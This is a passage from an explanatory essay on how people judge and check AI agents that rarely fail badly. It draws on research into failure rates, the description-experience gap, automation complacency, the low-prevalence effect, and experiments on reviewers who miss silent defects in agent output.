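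These numbers come only from failures, so they leave out the runs where agents noticed and corrected their mistakes. Long tasks are safer than the formula suggests because agents can recover, but an early mistake that goes uncorrected can make a single failure much more severe.

Counting every step can also exaggerate the risk. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The number of steps that can do damage is a better guide to the risk than the total.

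### Pooling records across users

Twelve people can complete 30,000 tasks in a year, while one person may need twelve years. If a thousand users of the agent in the example shared their records, they could expect to record about 250 severe failures a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12%. A user who has never seen a severe failure could then learn from those who have how often such failures happen and how much damage they do.

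Self-driving cars show how well this can work. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. A single car driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 1,200 years to go that far. Even this record is much more informative about serious injuries than about deaths, because only about three deaths would be expected over that distance at the human rate Kalra and Paddock used.

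Pooling records across users works if they report severe failures honestly, run the same version of the agent and give it similar work. The agent's failures must also be independent across users. If one fault can affect every user on the same day, a million tasks without a severe failure are much weaker evidence than they appear.

A pooled record also shows that a risk can be small for one user and large for all users together. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. For the thousand users in the example, 250 severe failures a year would cost $25 million.

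### What accuracy leaves out

Pooled records would be more useful if they included more than whether each task succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety and three other properties of agents separately from accuracy. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction or a broken tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail.

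Their measure of consistency shows how much accuracy can hide. They run each task several times, calculate the success rate *p* for that task, and average this quantity over all tasks:

$$(2p-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a perfect consistency score of 1. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first agent.

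Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made tools fail. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

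Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models stated an overall level of confidence closer to their success rate. On GAIA, though, they hadn't become noticeably better at telling which answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

This weakness makes checking more expensive. Suppose all the severe failures in the running example occur in the 5% of tasks that touch live customer data. Checking only those 125 tasks would cost $375 a year and prevent about $20,000 of expected loss, while checking all 2,500 would cost $7,500 and prevent only about $800 more.

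The safety results are encouraging, since the newest models broke far fewer rules and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But the test had only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if none had contained a severe violation, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of severe violations at about 1 in 43. A test of this size can show that an agent often breaks rules, but it is unlikely to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

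### When the average is enough

The average error rate is a good guide to risk when no failure can do much more harm than an ordinary one, such as when an agent suggests titles for a blog post and the user picks one. It also works if severe failures rise and fall in proportion to ordinary errors and the user knows the ratio. The running example has 200 ordinary errors for every severe failure, so a user who knew this could work out the severe risk from the errors they see.

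Making failures reversible can have the same effect. Suppose a backup cuts the cost of a severe failure in the example from $100,000 to $2,000. The expected loss falls from $10.40 to $0.60 per task, and the $3 check saves only $0.48, so the user who looked shortsighted earlier is now right to stop checking. This check costs more than it saves whenever a severe failure costs less than about $33,500.

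Engineers have long used this approach for software they can't prove is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection than that, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

But backups cover less than people might expect. Restoring a deleted table is possible, but no backup can undo the leak of a medical record. Restarting the agent from an earlier point doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough to rescue 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

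### The human baseline

A person doing the same work will make severe mistakes too. Suppose an employee in the running example makes ordinary errors on 3% of tasks and a severe one on 1 task in 5,000. The expected loss is $20.60 per task, almost twice the agent's. In this case, using the employee instead of the agent to avoid a $100,000 loss would make such a loss more likely.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that because human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients even if nobody could show that it was extremely reliable. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* applies the same reasoning to driving, where human error causes more than 90% of crashes.

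The evidence from driving now strongly supports this view. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, or about three crashes where people would have had 58. Waymo adjusted the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had raised one limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

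An independent study also favoured Waymo, though by less. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap between 68% and 95% suggests, but only tentatively, that an overall crash rate can also understate how much safer the cars are where safety matters most. The two results cover different crashes and different distances, so they aren't directly comparable.

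Being safer than a person is a good reason to use an agent, but the agent's work may still be worth checking. In the running example, the $3 check prevents $8.32 of loss per task, however careless the employee was. A fair comparison should also include the checks that people already face. If a manager used to review the employee's riskiest changes, the employee with that review should be compared to the agent with whatever review it will get.

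The human baseline is also hard to measure for office work. Waymo can compare its cars with police records covering enormous distances, but a company that wants to know how often its staff wipe a database or email confidential files to the wrong client has to count those mistakes itself. The rule of three applies to people as well, so an employee who completes 2,500 tasks a year without a disaster has shown only that their disaster rate is probably below 1 in 833.

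An agent with a lower failure rate than an employee can still cause more severe failures in total, because it costs so little that a company can give it much more work. Suppose an employee causes one severe failure in 5,000 tasks, which comes to two every four years. An agent with half that failure rate, given five times as many tasks, would cause five in the same period. The extra work may well be worth the additional failures, but a company that prepared for two every four years will need to prepare for more.

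## Do people underweight failures they have rarely or never seen?

Someone who knew that an agent fails severely once in 10,000 tasks could work out whether a check is worth doing. Most users don't know the failure rate and go by their own experience. Psychologists have found that people treat the same risk differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it from experience. People who learn from experience tend to act as if a rare risk were even rarer than it is.

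### Reading about a risk and living with it

People make a decision from description when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as when a leaflet lists a medicine's side effects. They make a decision from experience when they have only their own past results. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* with a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents may read that number online. Their doctor knows it too, but has probably vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure and may worry less.

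In an experiment published in 2004, 100 students in Haifa made a set of choices between two options. The experiment used six such problems in all. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that option. They could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which option to play for real money.

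In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. On the other five problems, the two groups also differed in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

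The loss problem resembles deciding whether to check an agent's work. Checking takes a little effort every time, while skipping the check usually does no harm but occasionally leads to a large loss.

### Unlucky samples

The students clicked a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

Small samples are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss. On average they will see two losses, but about 392 of them will see one or none, 285 will see exactly two, and 323 will see three or more. The average is still two because some people see far more losses than that. The imbalance grows as the event becomes rarer or the sample smaller.

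The students' choices seem to have depended heavily on what they had seen. In the loss problem, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. These numbers are small, but much larger studies also point to the small samples people draw as the main cause of the gap.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people could sample freely, they typically drew 20 times, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Among people who had missed an outcome, the typical participant chose the option with the better average in the draws they had seen 89% of the time. Their mistakes came largely from incomplete evidence, which fits the argument that people can check too little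 without misjudging anything they have observed.

The meta-analysis also shows that the original 2004 experiment found an unusually large effect. Choices from description and experience differed by an average of 36 percentage points in that experiment, but by 9.7 points across all the studies, or 13.4 by a second measure. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second.

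This limit matters for agents because checking still leaves some risk. The $3 check in the running example catches 80% of severe failures, so it lowers the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. If people see the decision to check as a choice between two risks, the effect on their behaviour may be smaller than the loss problem suggests.

### A few remembered cases

Something besides unlucky samples probably contributes to the gap. If they were the only cause, the gap would close once people had seen the rare outcome as often as its probability predicts. Wulff and colleagues list 11 comparisons in which researchers reduced or removed the sampling error, for instance by making everyone draw 100 times. The gap still ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8, though some of these methods had side effects that make the results hard to interpret.

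One explanation is that people rely on a few past cases even when they have many to draw on. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, explains why this would make them neglect rare events. If an event has probability *p*, most samples of *k* cases will not include it as long as

$$(1-p)^k > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If an event happens one time in 20, a random sample of up to 13 cases will more likely than not include no instance of it. Someone may have lived through hundreds of cases, including several bad ones, and still decide as if the event never happens because they recall only a dozen cases, none of them bad.

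It's less clear which cases come to mind. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%, which suggests that people give recent results more weight. But only 10 of the 21 studies in the meta-analysis found this pattern. Erev describes a stranger pattern, in which people were least likely to respond to a rare, extreme outcome about three rounds after it happened, and most likely 11 to 16 rounds after. He proposes that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Few situations resemble the moments just after a disaster, so people then have very few past cases to draw on.

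Relying on a few similar cases can be sensible when conditions keep changing. A user whose agent received a major update last week has good reason to give last year's results less weight. But if one of those results was the only severe failure the user has ever seen, they may be discounting their best evidence about the risk of severe failures.

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested whether people still underweight a rare failure when it is severe, which should make it easier to remember. In the study, 250 students chose repeatedly between pairs of doors. For one group, the choice was sometimes between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst result in the game. After each choice, the students saw what both doors had produced, so they saw the large losses even when they avoided the risky door. Even after 180 rounds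 of practice, this group took the gamble 79.1% of the time.

In the closest comparison, the rare bad outcome was winning nothing instead of 40 points, and students gambled 91.3% of the time. So people gave a rare loss more weight when it was extreme, but not nearly enough to cancel the underweighting. The 12-percentage-point difference may also have other causes, since one group faced losses and the other faced gains. In the researchers' simulations, the model that best matched the students' choices based each choice on three remembered outcomes, with a small boost for extreme ones.

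### When people overreact

Some experiments suggest the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict business students' performance from their application data. Participants could tie a cash bonus to their own predictions or to those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each one.

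The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, and in the two about airline traffic the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

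Experience can therefore make people trust a good tool too little. But these participants saw every mistake, because the right answer appeared after each prediction. When a defect is silent, users see no error to react to. The two sets of experiments are compatible, since both are consistent with people responding to the errors they see.

As a result, a user might closely watch an AI agent that keeps getting date formats wrong, and stop watching another whose work looks perfect but which occasionally emails client files to the wrong person.

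People also overreact to rare risks they read about. Erev cites a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two options cost the same on average, but only 20% took the gamble. Someone who reads in the news that an agent wiped a company's database may likewise check an agent's work more than the risk justifies.

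Most users of agents have both description, from some news reports, and experience, from a good deal of uneventful use. In an experiment that Erev describes, people read the full odds of a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, then made the choice 25 times. Before they saw any results, about half took the gamble. After five rounds with feedback, 65% did, although they still knew the odds. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, conclude from a wider review that experience often influences choices more than description does. They add that a warning has more influence when people receive it before they have had a run of safe experiences. A warning about deleted files may therefore work better when a user first sets up an agent than after six months without problems.

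Experiencing a disaster firsthand can have a much stronger effect. Hertwig and Wulff discuss the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself on a stove and then avoids cold stoves too. Likewise, a user who gives up on agents after one terrible failure will never find out whether the agents have improved. But the caution can fade. After a severe collision, young drivers less often braked hard or turned sharply for about two months, and then their risky driving partly returned.

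The closest evidence on agents is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 73 experienced users about ways that agents fail. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experiencing a failure may teach people to recognise it, or people may only be aware of having experienced the failures that are easy to spot. Participants also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice, so users may have experienced more of them than they realise.

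### Trust that starts high

This leaves open what people do when an AI system is often wrong and nobody tells them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. In the first four chats, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth chat, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind.

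| Participant's position before the fifth chat | Told the right answers after earlier chats? | Persuaded by adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The last two rows are the stronger evidence because they come from one experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. People who learned the right answers became much warier of the bad adviser. Without feedback, the bad adviser was at least as persuasive as the good one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

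Participants without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. In the earlier chats of that experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they followed its advice 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they didn't go on to distrust the adviser. Even with feedback, participants who were unsure of their own answer followed the bad adviser 61% of the time, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

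The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. When the adviser disagreed with a participant in the first chat, the AI changed the participant's mind 83% of the time and the human did so 50% of the time. After four correct answers, the AI's rate was 90%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. That may be slightly too strong, because a fairer comparison, which they made after the fact, showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

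These results change the first step of the argument that checking falls too low. That step assumed that people look closely at a new agent's work and relax as good results accumulate. If trust starts high, people may check too little from the first day, as long as nobody shows them the failures. This makes the problem broader, but people did adjust when they promptly learned the truth, which suggests that prompt feedback could help.

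The original version of the step, in which trust builds up with experience, still seems right for some kinds of reliance. Users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approve more often as they gained experience, which looks like this kind of trust. Letting an agent act on one's files is a much bigger commitment than accepting an answer in a quiz. The participants in the first three experiments were also students with no money at stake, and people with something to lose may start out warier. The students had only five short chats with advisers that the researchers had told to be persuasive.

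### From one in ten to one in 10,000

Hertwig and colleagues called any outcome with a probability of 20% or less "rare", and their rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%. The losses that had a 10% probability in the experiments are a thousand times more common than the severe failure in the running example.

The part of this underweighting that comes from small samples also applies to much rarer events, because it follows from arithmetic. Someone who draws 20 times has a 12% chance of never seeing a 10% event, but a 99.8% chance of never seeing a 1-in-10,000 event.

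The part of the underweighting that comes from memory is harder to extend from the laboratory to users of AI agents. In the laboratory, people neglect losses that they have seen several times. Most users of an agent have never seen a severe failure, so they have no such experience to forget. How much they worry will depend on what they have heard and can imagine, and people tend to give described risks too much weight. Someone who has just read about a disaster could overestimate a 1-in-10,000 risk many times over, and button-clicking experiments would not show this.

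The stakes also differ. Each point in the 2004 experiment was worth two cents, so the 32-point loss was 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, but those payments were small. Nobody has run the experiment with losses of $100,000, and Mason and colleagues' results suggest that people would give such a loss at least somewhat more weight.

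The percentages are also a poor measure of how strongly people underweight a risk. In the loss problem, a student who treated the 10% chance as 9% would already have reason to gamble, because 9% of 32 is less than 3. The user in the running example would have to underweight the risk about threefold, because the $3 check stays worthwhile unless they treat a 1-in-10,000 risk as smaller than about 1 in 30,000. A slight bias would therefore not make them stop checking, but ignoring severe failures altogether would. People who decide based on three remembered cases will usually ignore such failures.

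The laboratory evidence therefore supports the claim that people who rely on their own uneventful experience underweight rare failures, but it does not establish by how much. Evidence from real hazards has the same limitation. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to leave. Hertwig and Wulff note that most of them have never seen it erupt, though homes, jobs and families presumably also keep them there.

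## Does human checking get worse as the AI makes fewer errors?

People who underweight a rare failure may decide not to check for it, for example by turning on auto-approve instead of looking at each action. But people who do check can still miss an error, such as a bug in a code change they have read. They can also drift from careful reading to skimming without deciding to, and may still believe they checked properly.

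The argument that people check too little depends on checkers having a fair chance of finding the problem. If that chance shrinks as the AI improves, telling people to check more will help less than expected.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In a 1993 experiment, aviation psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while also doing other tasks by hand. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting failures than the others. The researchers attributed this to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than one should because it seems dependable.

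When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A review of later experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Many people divide their attention this way when they use agents. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

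The 1993 result is about steady versus changing reliability, so it doesn't quite show that people are more likely to miss an error when a machine makes fewer of them. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman made failures much rarer, using automation that failed only once in a session. People who had other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. The long run of good performance may have made them less attentive, but they may also have been tired.

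### When errors become rarer

Visual search experiments directly vary how often the target appears. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, give two reasons for it. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to say that a target is present. The same problem arises in breast-cancer screening, where only three or four cases in a thousand turn out to be cancer.

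Knowing how rare the target is doesn't prevent the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Before each block of images, the students learned what share was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells.

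These people were searching without AI help. The most direct test with AI is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés. Recruiters who received a higher-quality AI judged the applicants less accurately than those who received a lower-quality one. They also put in less effort, spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Since Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs, the difference is unlikely to come from careless recruiters choosing better tools. But the shorter times suggest that recruiters partly chose to check less, so the experiment doesn't separate errors they looked for and missed from errors they didn't look for.

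People can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while the target tools became 50 times rarer, so the total number missed fell by more than 90%. By this reasoning, a better agent should leave fewer undetected errors even if its users become less attentive.

That reassurance holds only if severe failures become rarer along with ordinary errors. The table below uses the costs from the running example, $20 for an ordinary error and $100,000 for a severe failure, which occurs once in 10,000 tasks. It assumes that a reviewer checks every task and misses both kinds of failure at the rates in Wolfe's experiment.

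| | Early agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an ordinary error | 50% | 1% |
| Share of failures the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
| Loss per task from missed ordinary errors | $0.70 | $0.06 |
| Loss per task from missed severe failures | $0.70 | $3.00 |
| Total loss per task | $1.40 | $3.06 |

The improved agent makes one-fiftieth as many ordinary errors, but the total loss more than doubles because the reviewer now misses more of the severe failures. The total loss would have fallen if severe failures had also dropped below about 45% of their previous frequency. This example is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether people reviewing an agent's code become less attentive at the same rate as people looking for tools in pictures.

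### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent's code to be correct in two tasks, to fail the automatic checks in two, and to pass the checks but contain a silent defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

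Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Hardly any of these failures came from skipping the check. The researchers traced what participants did in each task, and their counts account for all 43 failures:

| What the participant did | Failures |
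|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To catch the defect, participants had to think to test refunds or spot the mistake by reading the code.

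Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this difference may be the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, but their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat better. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking as 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale in the task where they caught the defect. Instead of asking reviewers whether they are confident, a manager might therefore learn more by asking whether they checked more or less thoroughly than usual.

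Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. That fits the table of failures, since someone can know how to use an agent without knowing which part of the code to test.

The researchers also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterward, and overall it didn't. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round of tasks and 40% of those that came after it. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One explanation is that a failure makes people alert and a single success relaxes them again.

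That would be a striking result, but it is based on twelve people in one group and six in the other. The counts for the two groups also add up to 13 fixed defects, while the overall rate of 40% implies 14, and one extra success would matter a lot in a group of 11. Fading alertness doesn't fully explain the pattern, because if the effect of the visible failure had worn off, participants should have gone back to fixing about 39% of silent defects, not 9%. A correct task after a failure may be unusually reassuring, or the result may be partly bad luck. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

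The 39% is uncertain for other reasons too. The share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than most people would expect from a good agent. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code review, people may catch even fewer defects when defects are rare.

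### Nurses with a misleading prediction

A much larger experiment tested what happens when the AI is wrong but people have the relevant facts in front of them. For a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They reviewed some cases without AI and others with its prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes highlighting relevant data, or both. Participants did well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who weren't.

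*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate. They did 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that they no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, so at the worst end of the range they were more worried about the wrong patients.

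The AI had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and a misleading prediction led participants to get those cases wrong too, even though the patient's vital signs and lab results were always on the screen. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers don't blame laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

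This pattern is easy to miss in an average. Suppose every prediction is either very accurate, raising nurses' performance by 60%, or very misleading, lowering it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges). If the AI misleads nurses in one case out of 20, their average performance still improves by about 52%. A hospital that looked only at the average would see a large improvement, even though the patients the AI misjudged would be worse off than if the nurses had worked alone.

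Most participants were students, and they worked on past cases, so no patient was at risk. The study also didn't vary the AI's overall error rate. It is therefore good evidence that a wrong prediction can override what people would otherwise have noticed, but not that this gets worse as the AI becomes more reliable.

### When a missed failure is not complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used Moray's idea that imperfect monitoring can be sensible to object to the research on complacency. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Suppose an operator is watching several instruments and the best schedule is to check one of them every 20 minutes. If that instrument shows a fault for five minutes and then returns to normal, an operator who follows the schedule will miss the fault three times out of four. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work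 out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

The early automation experiments don't meet this test. People have less reason to keep checking automation when its reliability is constant than when it keeps changing, and the participants had other tasks that needed their attention. Doing those tasks well may have meant missing failures in the automation.

Part of the low-prevalence effect may be reasonable too. If only one image in 100 contains a tool, and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, someone who is unsure should usually say there isn't one. The extra misses are a mistake if missing a target does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does in luggage screening. An experiment has to specify how bad each kind of error is before it can show that people are trading off misses and false alarms wrongly.

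Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters comes closer to showing that people check less than they should, because the recruiters with the better AI made worse judgements. But they also saved time, and we can't tell whether they checked too little without knowing what that time was worth and how much harm a bad assessment did.

The nurses had the data in front of them, so the question is how much weight they should have given the AI's prediction. Deferring to an adviser that is usually right will do harm when it is wrong, but may still be the best policy overall. The researchers found that neither the nurses nor the AI did better in every case, so an ideal nurse would have followed the AI in some cases and overruled it in others. The experiment doesn't show whether a real nurse could have told these cases apart.

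Moray and Inagaki's objection is weakest against the programming experiment. In 37 of the 43 failures, participants had done more than run the required checks. Someone who sensibly chooses a quick check should also know that it may have missed something. By the end of the first round, 26 of the 36 participants had failed to fix a silent defect, and the researchers then showed them their results. In the second round, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, although they still failed to fix almost half of the defects. These studies better support the conclusion that people who have checked are too sure they would have found an error. None of them proves that people check less often than they should.

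### Better displays

One possible remedy is to make an agent's work easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. It shows users a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

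The first study showed how easily people can miss a small error. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer.

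The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This may explain the flowchart's low score, since a sensible plan doesn't show whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

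For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, linked each item to the relevant part of the trace, and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Participants identified errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

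The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace to 4.8. The researchers suspect that the display's green check marks may have contributed, since they appeared next to any requirement that the agent's own record marked as complete. The time saved is still useful, especially for routine work, but a display that relies on the agent's own account can repeat its mistakes and make them more convincing.

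The nurse study is another reason not to expect much from explanations. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the notes highlighting relevant data had very little influence once participants also saw the AI's prediction, shown as a solid red bar. Participants followed the bar even when the notes didn't support it.

### Feedback and planted errors

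Telling people what they missed seems more promising. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. About the same share did extra checks in each round (92% and 91%), but participants recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Everyone received feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people became warier of a bad AI adviser when they learned the right answers.

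People rarely get this kind of feedback about severe failures, but an organisation can provide it by planting known errors in the work people review and telling them which ones they missed. Reviewers then also encounter errors more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

The best evidence that planting errors helps people catch real ones comes from medical images. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical data. The platform mixes images with known answers in with the unlabelled ones and tells people whether they got the known ones right. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. The change also made people more willing to call a cell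 cancerous, so an organisation that plants errors should expect more false alarms.

Planting errors also lets an organisation measure how well its checks work. A company may need decades to learn how often its agent fails severely, but it can learn within weeks what share of planted failures its reviewers catch. If they catch 20 of 50, the true share is probably between about 26% and 54%. In the running example, the $3 check is worth making only if it catches at least about 27% of severe failures, so even a small audit could show that a check is clearly too weak or probably good enough.

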